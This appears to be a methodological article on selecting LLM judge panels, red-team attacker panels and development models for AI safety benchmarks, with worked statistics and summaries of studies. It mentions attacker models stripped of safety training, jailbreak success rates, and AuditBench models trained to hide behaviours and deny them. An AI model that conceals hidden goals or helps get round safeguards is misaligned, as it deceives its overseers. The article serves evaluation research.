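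The adopted panel also ranked third of the five in how closely its risk scores tracked the human scores across tasks, with a correlation of 0.840. The panel of K-EXAONE, Kanana 2 and o4-mini reached 0.872, and o4-mini alone, in its reasoning mode, reached 0.855. These differences are small, and all five panels support the benchmark's main conclusions, but a team that plans to publish failure rates should still compare candidates on those rates.

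A single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, rather than the panel, sorted the rubric items into types of harm, which determine whether an item counts once, twice or three times in the risk score. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.592. Two people doing the same sorting had a kappa of only 0.57 with each other, so the categories seem hard to tell apart, and adding two more judges might not have helped much.

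### Near-ties at the top

Rein and colleagues ranked all 455 panels by their average kappa with three clinicians. The top panel scored 0.0011 higher than the second-ranked panel, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to +0.010. When the team resampled the calibration items, the top panel scored higher than the second in only 60.6% of the samples.

The winner's rank also depended on the disclaimer criteria, which carry about 5% of the rubric weight. Rein and colleagues found that without them the winner dropped to 14th place, though it was only 0.002 behind the new leader (0.672 against 0.674). They describe their panel as one of a large set of near-equivalent choices, which seems right.

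The team then checked how much of the winning panel's kappa was selection noise. They set some tasks aside, ranked all 455 panels on the rest, and scored the top-ranked panel on the held-out tasks.

| How the team estimated kappa | Kappa | How often the same panel won |
|---|---|---|
| Same 75 tasks for choosing and scoring | 0.732 | – |
| One task set aside at a time | 0.726 | 73 of 75 times |
| A fifth of the tasks set aside, repeated 20 times | 0.721 | 51% of the time |

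Setting one task aside still leaves 74, so it isn't surprising that the same panel kept ranking first. The last row better shows how stable the choice is. Choosing a panel using 60 tasks gave a different result about half the time, but the panels chosen were nearly as good. The inflation of about 0.01 is small, probably because there were almost 3,000 judgments and many of the panels share members.

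Such studies usually lack a random baseline, but a further check by Rein and colleagues comes close to one. They rescored all 25 models with a panel of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Luna, none of which was in their own panel. This panel ranked 308th of 455 with a kappa of 0.718, so a panel drawn at random from the same pool had about a two-in-three chance of scoring higher. Carefully selected panels scored 0.721 to 0.726 on tasks not used to select them. Unless the bottom third of panels is much worse, ranking all 455 gained very little over a random draw. This result depends on the pool, which was already limited to 15 capable models.

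The two panels ranked the 25 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. No model moved more than two places, and the top five stayed in the same order. But the alternative panel scored models 4.5 points lower on average, and the median model's score fell from 71.4% of the weighted criteria to 66.6%. A claim that one model handles crises better than another could therefore hold under either panel, but a claim that the typical model meets 71% of what clinicians ask for would depend on which panel did the scoring.

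The best panels are often nearly tied with the best single judge. Lee and colleagues' winning panel beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.007 and o4-mini by 0.008 in F1. That panel was the best of 2,024, while the single judge was the best of 24, so the panel's score was more likely to be inflated by luck, and its small lead could easily be due to chance. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, which tested judges on responses to users with signs of psychosis, the best single judge had a kappa of 0.75 with human labels and the jury had 0.74. Keeman and Keeman cite that result in *aipsy-judge* and warn that one member that misses failures makes a panel's average more lenient.

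### Choosing judges because they agree

Cohen and colleagues chose their judges without using human scores. They took all 63 models under test as candidates and looked for the group of three or more that agreed most when scoring responses on a scale from 1 (unsafe advice with no warning) to 3 (a refusal with a clear warning). They excluded groups containing closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-5. Before those exclusions, there were 39,711 possible groups of three alone. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters and treats a two-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. They reasoned that capable judges should converge on the truth, so the group that agrees most is probably closest to it.

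Choosing the judges who agree with each other most works if their errors are unrelated. Two judges with unrelated errors agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no labels if each is right 95% of the time, but on only 68% if each is right 80% of the time. If some candidates share errors, however, the rule can pick a bad panel. Suppose three judges label ten responses and all make the same three mistakes. They agree on every response, and their majority is right on seven. Three other judges make one mistake each, on different responses. Any two of them agree on only eight responses, but their majority is right on all ten. The rule picks the first panel, which is less accurate, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

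Excluding related models removes the most obvious cases of shared mistakes, but models from different developers also share many, so the chosen judges still have to be compared with human scores. Cohen and colleagues did this with 90 responses that three student interns had scored. The interns discussed their disagreements and could change their scores, after which they differed on only one response. The three chosen judges had rank correlations of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.87 with the human scores, placing all three among the top five candidates.

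That is a good result for a rule that uses no labels, and selection noise had less chance to inflate it because the human scores weren't used to choose the judges. It probably helped that the task was easy, since the instructions told each judge what the hidden danger was, while the chatbots under test had to notice it themselves. The same rule could do much worse on responses where the danger is in dispute.

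The published figures are also weak evidence that the judges shared errors. If the judges' departures from the human scores were unrelated, the correlation between two judges should be roughly the product of their correlations with the human scores, or about 0.79 to 0.83. The actual correlations were 0.91 to 0.96. Either the judges made some of the same mistakes, or they agreed on the right score for some responses that the interns had scored wrongly. Cohen and colleagues tested the judges one at a time, so their check doesn't show how often the majority vote was wrong.

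### Cutting five judges to three

Shang and colleagues used five judges for validation but only three to score the full benchmark, to save money. They kept what they considered the most capable reasoning model from each of three major developers. People had labelled 243 samples for whether the agent recognised the risk, what type of action it took, and whether the action was safe.

The team reports that agreement with the human labels fell slightly, from 76.5% to 74.7%, while the number of samples without a winning label fell from 17 to 10. Both percentages exclude those samples, so readers can calculate the number of correct labels.

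| Outcome on 243 samples | Five judges | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 173 | 174 |
| Wrong label | 53 | 59 |
| No winning label | 17 | 10 |

The smaller panel got one more label right and six more wrong than the five-judge panel, in effect replacing seven unresolved cases with one correct answer and six errors. An evaluator who needs a verdict on every case loses nothing by using the smaller panel, but one who sends unresolved cases to people might prefer five judges.

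When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label 97.7% of the time. That figure can't be applied to the panel of three, because removing judges can only increase the number of unanimous verdicts. Removing two judges at random makes a 4–1 vote unanimous 40% of the time and a 3–2 vote unanimous 10% of the time. A removed judge had dissented on every one of these added unanimous verdicts, so a rise in agreement among the judges after a cut doesn't show that the smaller panel is better.

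The safe-or-unsafe label matters most, because Shang and colleagues' main results depend on it. The five judges matched the human label on 66 of 84 samples (78.6%, 95% interval 68.7% to 86.0%), while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. The team deliberately included samples on which the judges disagreed, so the error rate over the whole benchmark may well be lower than one in five. Even so, a difference of two or three points between models would be hard to trust with these judges. The main finding is a much larger difference. Leading models act unsafely in 27 to 40% of cases where there is no safe way to fulfil the request, compared with 5 to 7% where there is one.

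### When a judge also takes the test

All 12 judges on these four panels are, or appear to be, among the systems under test. In Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, the top-scoring model was Mistral-small-3.2-24b, and one of the three judges was Mistral-small-24b. That judge can decide a majority vote only when the other two disagree. A rule against putting two models from the same family on a judging panel doesn't prevent a judge from scoring a model from its own family.

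Rein and colleagues show that a model's score can fall when the judge from the same developer is removed, even if that judge did not favour the model. With three judges, a reply meets a criterion if two of them mark it as met. With only two judges left, both must do so, and every model's score drops. The drop is largest when the removed judge is lenient, because its vote had often been one of the two. The team therefore measured the drop separately for each judge, using the 14 models that did not share a developer with any judge on the panel.

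| Judge removed | Drop for unrelated models, in points | Drop for the same developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.6 | 4.7 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 to 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

If a judge favoured its developer's models, removing it would lower their scores clearly more than other models' scores, and it didn't. This mattered for the overall result because the top-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, and the most lenient judge both come from Meta. Removing that judge lowered Muse Spark 1.2's score by 6.9 points, less than the average drop of 7.6 points for that removal. Comparing it with the average drop over all three removals, 5.3 points, would have wrongly suggested favouritism.

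Shang and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the related judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of removing it, so there were always three votes. The share of actions labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 points for any model, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. A replacement can still be stricter or more lenient than the original judge, so the cleanest design would also rescore some unrelated models with the same substitute.

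Llama 4 Maverick came last of the 25 models on Rein and colleagues' benchmark and met only about 20% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, yet it belongs to the judge panel that agreed best with clinicians. Its leniency may balance the strictness of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rubric also tells the judge what to look for, while a model answering a distressed user has to work that out alone. Poor performance as a chatbot is therefore not enough reason to rule out a candidate judge.

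Because many of the panels agree with people about equally well, evaluators lose little by choosing one that is cheap, never refuses to judge, and has no member or close relative among the systems under test.

### What to publish so that others can check the choice

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the full table of votes, with every candidate judge's verdict on every calibration item next to the human labels. Readers can use it to score panels of any size, under any pooling rule, without running a model. They can also average the scores of all possible three-judge panels to get the expected score of a randomly drawn panel on those items. Rein and colleagues release the results for all 455 of their panels, so anyone can calculate this baseline for the researchers' pool of judges.

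An evaluator who reports the winning panel's score should also report how many panels were compared, how the best single judge did on the same items, and an estimate from data that played no part in the choice. This estimate requires no new labels if the evaluator repeats the selection several times with different tasks set aside, as Rein and colleagues did. The selection must be redone each time because, if the evaluator picks a panel using all the data and then scores it on some of the tasks, those tasks have already influenced the choice. Each task must be entirely in the selection data or entirely in the held-out data, because several judgments of the same response tend to be right or wrong together.

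Misses and false alarms should be reported separately, along with the share of harmful items in the calibration set, so that readers can calculate how the panel would do where harm is rarer. They can't do this from F1 or kappa alone. Results should also be reported for each language and type of harm, because an overall figure would have hidden the English panel's poor result on Korean tasks and how much a ranking can depend on disclaimers.

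Practical problems can also affect the voting. Rein and colleagues found that a judge sometimes returned its whole list of verdicts twice. Counting both copies would have given that judge two votes out of four, so they merged them. This happened in only 48 of 161,550 records, but the released files still contain the duplicates, so anyone recalculating the scores has to merge them again. Four of their 15 candidate judges also disappeared from the service that hosted them before the study ended, leaving saved votes as the only way to check them. One of the four belonged to the runner-up panel, so the team couldn't rescore the benchmark with that panel.

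If the budget allows one more run, the evaluator should rescore the benchmark, or a random part of it, with a panel that shares no judges with the first. This shows directly which of the published conclusions depend on the choice of judges, whereas agreement with human labels shows how good the judges are on a few hundred responses.

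## Choosing attackers for a red-team panel

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. A weak attacker only wastes queries and checking time, because it can't undo what the other attackers found. A weak judge, by contrast, can help outvote a correct one.

Evaluators should judge an attacker panel by its coverage, the number of distinct failures its members find together. An attacker is valuable for the failures it finds that the others miss. Most studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or harmful requests on which an attacker succeeds. An attacker that succeeds 500 times by exploiting the same weakness has a high success rate but gives the developer only one thing to fix.

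### Four attackers and ten failures

Suppose a system has ten known types of failure, and an evaluator can afford two of these four attackers.

| Attacker | Types found | Number found | New types if added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 | – |
| B | 2 to 6 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7, 8 and 9 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 and 10 | 2 | 1 |

Top-k selection picks A and B, which together find six types, no more than A finds alone. Greedy selection starts with A and adds C, which brings the total to nine. No other pair finds more, though greedy selection guarantees only a share of the best possible total. The six possible pairs find between five and nine types and average seven, so a random pair does better on average than the two strongest attackers. If the panel has room for a third attacker, adding D to A and C brings the total to all ten types. B, C and D also find all ten, without the strongest attacker.

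Attackers don't find the same failures on every run. If attacker i finds a given failure with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent, the panel finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). Adding a second run of attacker A can therefore also improve the panel. It adds 9 percentage points for a failure that A finds 90% of the time, 16 points for one it finds 20% of the time, and nothing for one it never finds. A different attacker adds more than a second run of A only if it is good at finding failures that A usually misses.

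### Reliable attackers and varied attackers

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a deliberately vulnerable server with three services. The target was ordinary software, not an AI system, but few other studies repeat attacks often enough to measure consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most reliable attacker, breaking into all three services in 85 runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 56 runs but varied its attacks the most, using 98 different sequences of attack stages, compared with 48 for Gemini. Qwen2.5-coder, a small model run locally, broke into all three services in 25 runs and used 69 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4 is hard to compare with the others because a service outage cut short 39 of its runs and it ran at a higher temperature.

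Different sequences can lead to the same failure, so this kind of variety doesn't measure how many different failures the attackers find. But Erdem also reports how often each model achieved five separate outcomes, such as listing private files or reading stored login details. Applying the formula above to these rates gives the expected number of outcomes that one or two runs would achieve.

| First run | Alone | With a Gemini run | With a GPT-4o-mini run | With a Qwen run |
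|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-coder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Adding Qwen, the model with the fewest full successes, to a Gemini run helps much more than running Gemini again. Qwen read the login details in 60% of its runs and Gemini in 2%. However, two runs of GPT-4o-mini do at least as well as any mixed pair, so mixing models isn't always better than repeating a good one. The setup may explain some of the differences, because Qwen kept its whole conversation in memory while the other models kept only about the last five exchanges.

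### One tuned agent or several simple ones

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a single attacker with an ensemble. It tested GPT-4o-mini as an agent with tools, using Go-Explore, a search algorithm that records the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. One agent with tuned settings found five verified failures, all of the same type. An ensemble of three simpler agents found only two, but they were of different types, which gave the ensemble broader coverage.

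This is weak evidence for ensembles. Both failures the ensemble found came from one of its three agents. The comparison also used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in the search. In another of the study's experiments, the number of alerts ranged from 0 to 16 when only the seed changed. The study varied the agents' settings and seeds but not their model families, so it didn't test whether attackers from different developers complement one another.

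Bhatt and colleagues also ran panels of up to 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. A panel of about 20 agents found four types of failure. Increasing the panel to 100 agents raised the number of failures to 54 but added no new types. When the team put a filter in front of the target, panels of every size found at most one type. Adding a different kind of attacker would probably have been a better use of the money than adding more copies of the same one.

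The study also shows why evaluators need to verify failures before counting them. Between 70% and 90% of the alerts were false. One configuration raised 18 alerts, none of which was a real attack. Because that was the most alerts in its comparison, an evaluator who ranked attackers by alerts would have chosen it first.

### How capable an attacker needs to be

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of attacker models. It covers more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, all tested on the same 50 harmful requests. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam (rank correlation above 0.84). Success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

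They fit a curve for each target. With logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the median curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

An attacker that scores the same as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the success rate falls to about 8%. Individual targets can differ greatly from these estimates, and four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their scores.

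An attacker much weaker than the target will therefore probably add little, however unusual it is. But general model rankings are only a rough guide to attacking ability. In Alotaibi and colleagues' study, the strongest of eight attackers was a small model. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was more closely related to scores on the social-science parts of the exam than to scores on the science and engineering parts, so a coding leaderboard could be a poor way to choose attackers.

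These success rates don't show whether two attackers succeed on the same requests. One hint that weaker attackers can complement stronger ones is that two of the study's four attack methods did worse overall but better on the more robust targets. A panel can therefore vary its methods as well as its models. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) found that changing the method can matter a lot. With the same weak attacker model, the paper's own method succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for the best competing method, and produced more diverse attacks.

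Attackers must also be willing to attack. Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' safety training before the experiment so that refusals wouldn't affect the results, but ordinary models may still refuse. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that auditor models which refuse to play a malicious user, or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, make the target's risk look lower than it is. Evaluators should run a quick test for refusals before comparing coverage.

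Another option is a model trained specifically to attack. One such model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), had a higher average success rate on a set of attack scenarios than both prompted frontier models and human red-teamers. Its developers also say, from reading its attacks, that they are very diverse. But training on success alone can make attacks less diverse. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only when it succeeded and measured how much its attacks differed in meaning. After 12 training updates against a fixed target, the attacks had half their original spread. When the target was trained as well, they kept 89%. Tava ran each condition only once, but the result is a reason to measure a trained attacker's coverage separately from its success rate. Two attackers trained with the same reward might also converge on the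 same weaknesses.

### What automated auditing tools report

Automated auditing tools use one model, the auditor, to create scenarios and talk to the target model, and another to judge the conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used five models as auditors against 14 targets, with 111 starting instructions. It found that no auditor was clearly best. o4-mini drew out much more misaligned behaviour than the others with an earlier version of the auditor's prompt, but lost that advantage when the prompt changed. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at testing Claude Sonnet models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had practical problems that held it back, such as confusing its role with the target's in about 10% of conversations.

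The main results are averages over all the auditors, which is reasonable for comparing targets but hides differences in what each auditor finds. If one auditor draws out a dangerous behaviour every time and the other four never do, the target's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.2. A target that behaves slightly badly with every auditor could get the same score. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also pools its main scores over two auditors from different developers. To choose between auditors, an evaluator would need to know which behaviours each one found that the others missed.

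*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of complementary strengths. It describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent tried to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. The default agent succeeded about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this above 50%. One tool that interprets the target's internal activity wasn't among the best overall, but on one group of targets it helped the agent detect hidden opposition to AI regulation 88% of the time, while the default agent never detected it. Ranking tools by average success would undervalue that one. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the investigator's tools but not its model, so the same pattern might not hold for attackers from different developers.

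### Estimating the failures nobody found

The overlap between the failures two attackers find can also help an evaluator estimate how many failures both missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one attacker finds 24 distinct failures, another finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second attacker found half of the first attacker's failures. If it finds half of all failures, its 20 must be half of a total of 40. In general, the estimated total is

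(number found by the first × number found by the second) / number found by both

The two attackers found 32 distinct failures between them, so about eight remain.

This estimate assumes that the second attacker is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first attacker found it. If both attackers tend to find the same easy failures, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. For example, suppose a system has 100 failures. Each attacker has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each attacker finds 20 failures, and 13 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 20/13, or about 31. Together the attackers have found 27 different failures, so the evaluator would think about four remain when the real number is 73.

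In the earlier example, attackers A and B share five failures, so the estimated total is 6 × 5/5 = 6. This suggests that they have found everything, but four types remain. The panel that is best at finding failures can also be useless for estimating how many are left. A and C are the best pair, but they share no failures, so the formula divides by zero.

There is little evidence on how much AI attackers overlap in the failures they find. The closest figure is from human security research, where *SoK* (2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held, previously unknown software vulnerabilities each year. Attackers built on similar language models might overlap much more, and there may be failures that none of them can find. Evaluators should therefore treat a high capture–recapture estimate as a warning, but not rely on a low one as proof of safety.

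### A fair test against random panels

None of these studies tests whether chosen attacker panels find more distinct failures than random ones. The case for choosing attackers by coverage therefore rests mostly on logic and indirect evidence, such as the hidden behaviour that only some tools could detect.

An evaluator can make this comparison without running a separate experiment for every panel. If 12 attackers each run alone against the same targets, the evaluator can combine their lists of failures afterwards and score all 495 possible panels of four. The evaluator would use some of the targets to choose one panel by success rate and another by greedy coverage, then compare both with the average of all 495 on the remaining targets. Testing on separate targets avoids rewarding attackers that merely suit the development models used to select attack prompts. Every panel should have the same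 total number of queries. A single attacker should also get that many, because otherwise a panel of four might find more failures simply by making four times as many attempts.

Success rates need to be compared using the same definition of success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to the same responses and found that the choice of method could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed more robust. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that success rates are estimates, and that comparing them is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are relevant to the claim being made. For a claim about coverage, the relevant quantity is the number of distinct failures.

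The evaluator must also decide in advance when two failures count as the same. In the Go-Explore study, the tuned agent wins five to two if every verified attack counts, but loses two to one if only distinct attack types count. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports both the rate at which its method finds unique verified failures and the number of threat categories covered.

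A convincing result would require many repeated runs. Bhatt and colleagues ran two settings on five seeds, and the number of alerts in the noisier setting had a standard deviation of 6. If panels varied that much, detecting a difference of three failures at two standard errors would take about 32 runs of each panel.

The models in *AuditBench* would be a good place to start because their hidden behaviours are known, which would also let the evaluator check whether capture–recapture gives the right total. The *AuditBench* investigator submits up to ten guesses per target, and one correct guess counts as success. A panel of four would have to share those ten guesses, or it could succeed more often just by making more guesses.

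## Choosing development models and systems under test

A team building a benchmark collects prompts from attackers and usually keeps only those that, according to a judge, made enough of its development models fail. Filtering saves money because a prompt that every system handles safely doesn't show which system is safer. It also makes the results depend on which development models the team used.

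### How filtering makes equal systems look unequal

Suppose systems X, Y and Z each answer 500 of 5,000 candidate prompts harmfully. Any two share 150 of those failures, and all three share 60. The systems are equally safe, but their measured failure rates depend on which of them also served as development models.

| Prompts the team keeps | Number kept | X fails | Y fails | Z fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
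| All candidates | 5,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Those X failed | 500 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Those X or Y failed | 850 | 59% | 59% | 28% |
| Those any of the three failed | 1,110 | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The table assumes that a system gives the same answer every time. Real systems' answers vary, so X would pass some of the items it had failed if it were run again, but it would probably still look worse than the others. Filtering with all three systems treats them equally, but a fourth system that is just as safe would probably look safer than all of them. Every filter also raises the failure rate far above the original 10%.

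The judge's mistakes also get through the filter. If a single development model answers 100 of the 5,000 prompts harmfully, and the judge catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,900 responses, the team keeps 198 prompts, almost half of them because of false alarms. Requiring failures from two development models helps, unless the judge makes the same mistake about both.

The most direct test of this unfairness comes from language-understanding tasks. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the filtering model's internal representation of each item, and removes the items that most classifiers get right. They then ranked separately trained versions of all 18 models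 on the remaining items. Almost every model fell several places when its own base model was used for the filtering, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked at or near the bottom.

Rankings also changed when an unrelated model did the filtering, but some of the change was probably noise. On MNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. When 18 models have such similar scores, a few items can reorder them.

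The stronger the filtering model, the more often human annotators disagreed about the remaining items. Some of those items may have been hard, while others were ambiguous or mislabelled. A safety benchmark built this way could rank systems on the prompts where people are least sure what counts as harm.

Phang and colleagues don't reject filtering, but they advise evaluators to test a wide range of models and not to use the filtering model's score as a measure of difficulty. They also suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, though it wouldn't remove the disputed items. They didn't test this, but two later safety benchmarks filtered with several models.

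### Selecting prompts on four small models

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built safety benchmarks from existing attacks. They turned 200 harmful goals into a large pool of prompts using eight published attack methods, four for single messages and four for conversations. They then used four small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) as development models to select 500 prompts, and tested ten other systems on those prompts.

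The study measures a benchmark's quality in three ways. Effectiveness is the attack success rate averaged over the systems under test. Separability is the share of system pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and ten systems form 45 pairs. Diversity has two parts. Coverage is the share of the original goals that appear in the benchmark, and versatility is the share of goals on which at least one prompt succeeds, averaged over systems.

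The results for single messages show how much depends on the rule for selecting prompts.

| Selection rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Best for each goal, then most models broken | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

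Choosing the prompts that broke the most development models raised effectiveness by 29 points over random selection, but the resulting benchmark separated only 32 of the 45 pairs of systems, compared with 39 for random prompts. A prompt that breaks every system can't help rank them. In conversations, however, the last rule separated 80% of pairs and random selection only 68.9%, so random prompts aren't always better for ranking.

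Effectiveness rose as Zhang and colleagues added development models and attack methods, and was well above the average for a single development model. This supports using several development models, but the comparison doesn't show which ones to add.

To check for bias, they rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama development models, and then without the Gemma one. If the original prompts were especially hard for systems related to the development models, attacks on those systems should succeed less often on the rebuilt benchmarks. Attack success against four related systems fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points. These drops are tiny, and without the same figures for unrelated systems, we can't tell whether they reflect bias or a slightly weaker benchmark.

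The rankings also changed little. Removing the Llama family reversed the order of three of the 45 pairs, and removing either Gemma or OLMo reversed two. Building a new benchmark entirely from prompts left out of the original reversed four. In this study, the choice of development family mattered no more than the choice of prompts. It probably helped that the development models came from three families and that none of them was in the ranking.

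### Three small models chosen for variety

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses three groups of models. The first is a "steering panel" of three small models, which answers new prompts that a prompt-writing system produces in rounds. If a round is too easy for the panel, the system writes harder prompts in the next one. A second group then answers all the candidate prompts, and its results determine which ones the benchmark keeps. The third group consists of the systems under test, which take no part in the selection.

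The steering panel consists of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Deniz and colleagues chose models from different families to reduce shared errors. They kept the sizes similar so that differences in behaviour would come from training, not capacity. They also wanted models with different scores on existing tests, although the three models' safety scores were close, ranging from 92.6% to 97.1%.

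The steering panel was chosen more for family diversity than for capability because it is only used to remove prompts that are far too easy or far too hard. The final prompts are selected using results from a second panel, which includes much larger models. The heaviest weight in that selection goes to p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that handle a prompt safely. This term is highest when half the models do and zero when all or none do.

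Selecting prompts on which the development models disagreed helped rank the systems. On safety, the chosen prompts separated 94% of pairs of systems by more than one percentage point, compared with 85% for random prompts from the same pool. For hallucination, the figures were 86% and 82%. A team that wants a ranking should therefore select prompts that divide its development models, which the most successful attacks often don't do.

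To test how much the choice of steering panel mattered, the team replaced the small models with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The new panel refused 76.8% of the safety prompts, compared with 58.6% for the small models. The safety benchmarks built with the two panels still ranked the systems almost identically, with a Kendall correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. The correlation for the hallucination benchmarks was 0.97.

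This is good evidence that small, cheap models are enough for steering, but it doesn't show that family diversity helps, because each panel's three models came from three different developers. Testing that would require a panel from a single family, such as three Qwen models.

The swap also happens to test whether steering with models that are later ranked is unfair, since all three replacements were among the systems under test. On hallucination, leaving them out of the comparison didn't change the agreement. But steering filters only mildly, and selecting the final prompts with those three models might have hurt them more.

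### Checking a finished benchmark for bias

A team that used some of its systems under test to filter questions can still check its results for bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical-safety benchmark, filtered its questions with models from five families and later compared those families with others. Two of the five, Claude and GPT, scored higher than the comparison group. The team plausibly attributes this to the models' safety training, but comparing average scores can't distinguish a safe model from one the filter favoured.

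A better check, which *JMedEthicBench* also uses, adjusts for the average scores of both the system and the prompt. For example, suppose a system fails 20% of all prompts, and the prompts its relative selected have a failure rate 10 points above average across all systems. The system should then fail about 30% of those prompts. If it fails 45%, the extra 15 points suggest that the filter was unfair to it.

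When models also write the test items, bias can help or hurt them. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version rules, no model did significantly better on items from its own developer's models. Gemini did worse, scoring 70.0% on its own items and 83.9% on those written by other models. But *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of translation, found self-bias when one model both wrote the source texts and judged the translations. The bias was highest for texts that closely resembled the model's other texts. Evaluators should therefore measure the bias instead of assuming its direction.

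### Three reasons to test several systems

Even with fair prompts, an evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion by testing the wrong systems. The choice of systems depends on whether the aim is to rank named products, estimate how common a failure is, or find out whether a method generalises.

A ranking of named products needs no sampling, because the evaluator has to test every product on the list. Several products can share a base model, since each is ranked separately, but the exact version of each matters. *SSP-Bench* labels GPT-5 mini as "GPT-5", Claude Haiku 4.5 as "Claude-4.5", and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash as "Gemini 3" in its main results. An appendix gives the full names, but anyone who reads only the ranking could credit or blame the wrong product.

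Luck also inflates the top score in a ranking, as it does when an evaluator picks the best of many judge panels. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks and corrected the leader's score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. It also gave each model a range of plausible ranks and grouped models into tiers, which is less misleading than a numbered list when scores are close.

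To estimate how common a failure is among deployed models, an evaluator needs to define a population, such as all chatbot conversations in one country in a given month. The evaluator can then test every large service and a random sample of the small ones. Suppose the large services handle 90% of conversations and fail in 2% of them, while the sampled small services fail in 12% of theirs. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%, or 3.0%. Even if the true failure rate for small services is 20%, the overall rate is only 3.8%, so a modest sample of them is enough.

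The prompts must also come from real use. The ten systems in Zhang and colleagues' study failed on 53% of randomly selected attack prompts and 82% of the most successful ones, but neither figure is an estimate of how often those systems cause harm in ordinary conversations.

To find out whether an attack, defence or benchmark generalises, the evaluator needs systems that differ as much as possible, including whole model families not used to develop the method. The exceptions matter more here than the average. One of Zhang and colleagues' ten systems was a Llama 3 model with a safety modification to its internal processing, and the attack prompts succeeded against it only about 7% of the time. The other nine must have averaged about 90%. A further test on 13 systems left that model out, and the prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time against every system. Someone who saw only the second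 test would think the prompts worked on all systems.

Five of the ten systems were also related to the development models, three built on Llama and two from the Gemma family. Their results show that the prompts carry over to larger, newer or modified relatives. Only the other five systems provide evidence that the prompts carry over to unrelated families.

### Ten systems, six with the same base

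Suppose an evaluator tests ten systems. Six are versions of one open-weight base model, and the other four are unrelated to it and to one another.

| System | Failure rate | Weight by system | Weight by family | Weight by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six versions of A | 11% on average | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 3% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 4% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| E | 5% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
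| **Pooled failure rate** | | **8.0%** | **5.0%** | **3.0%** |

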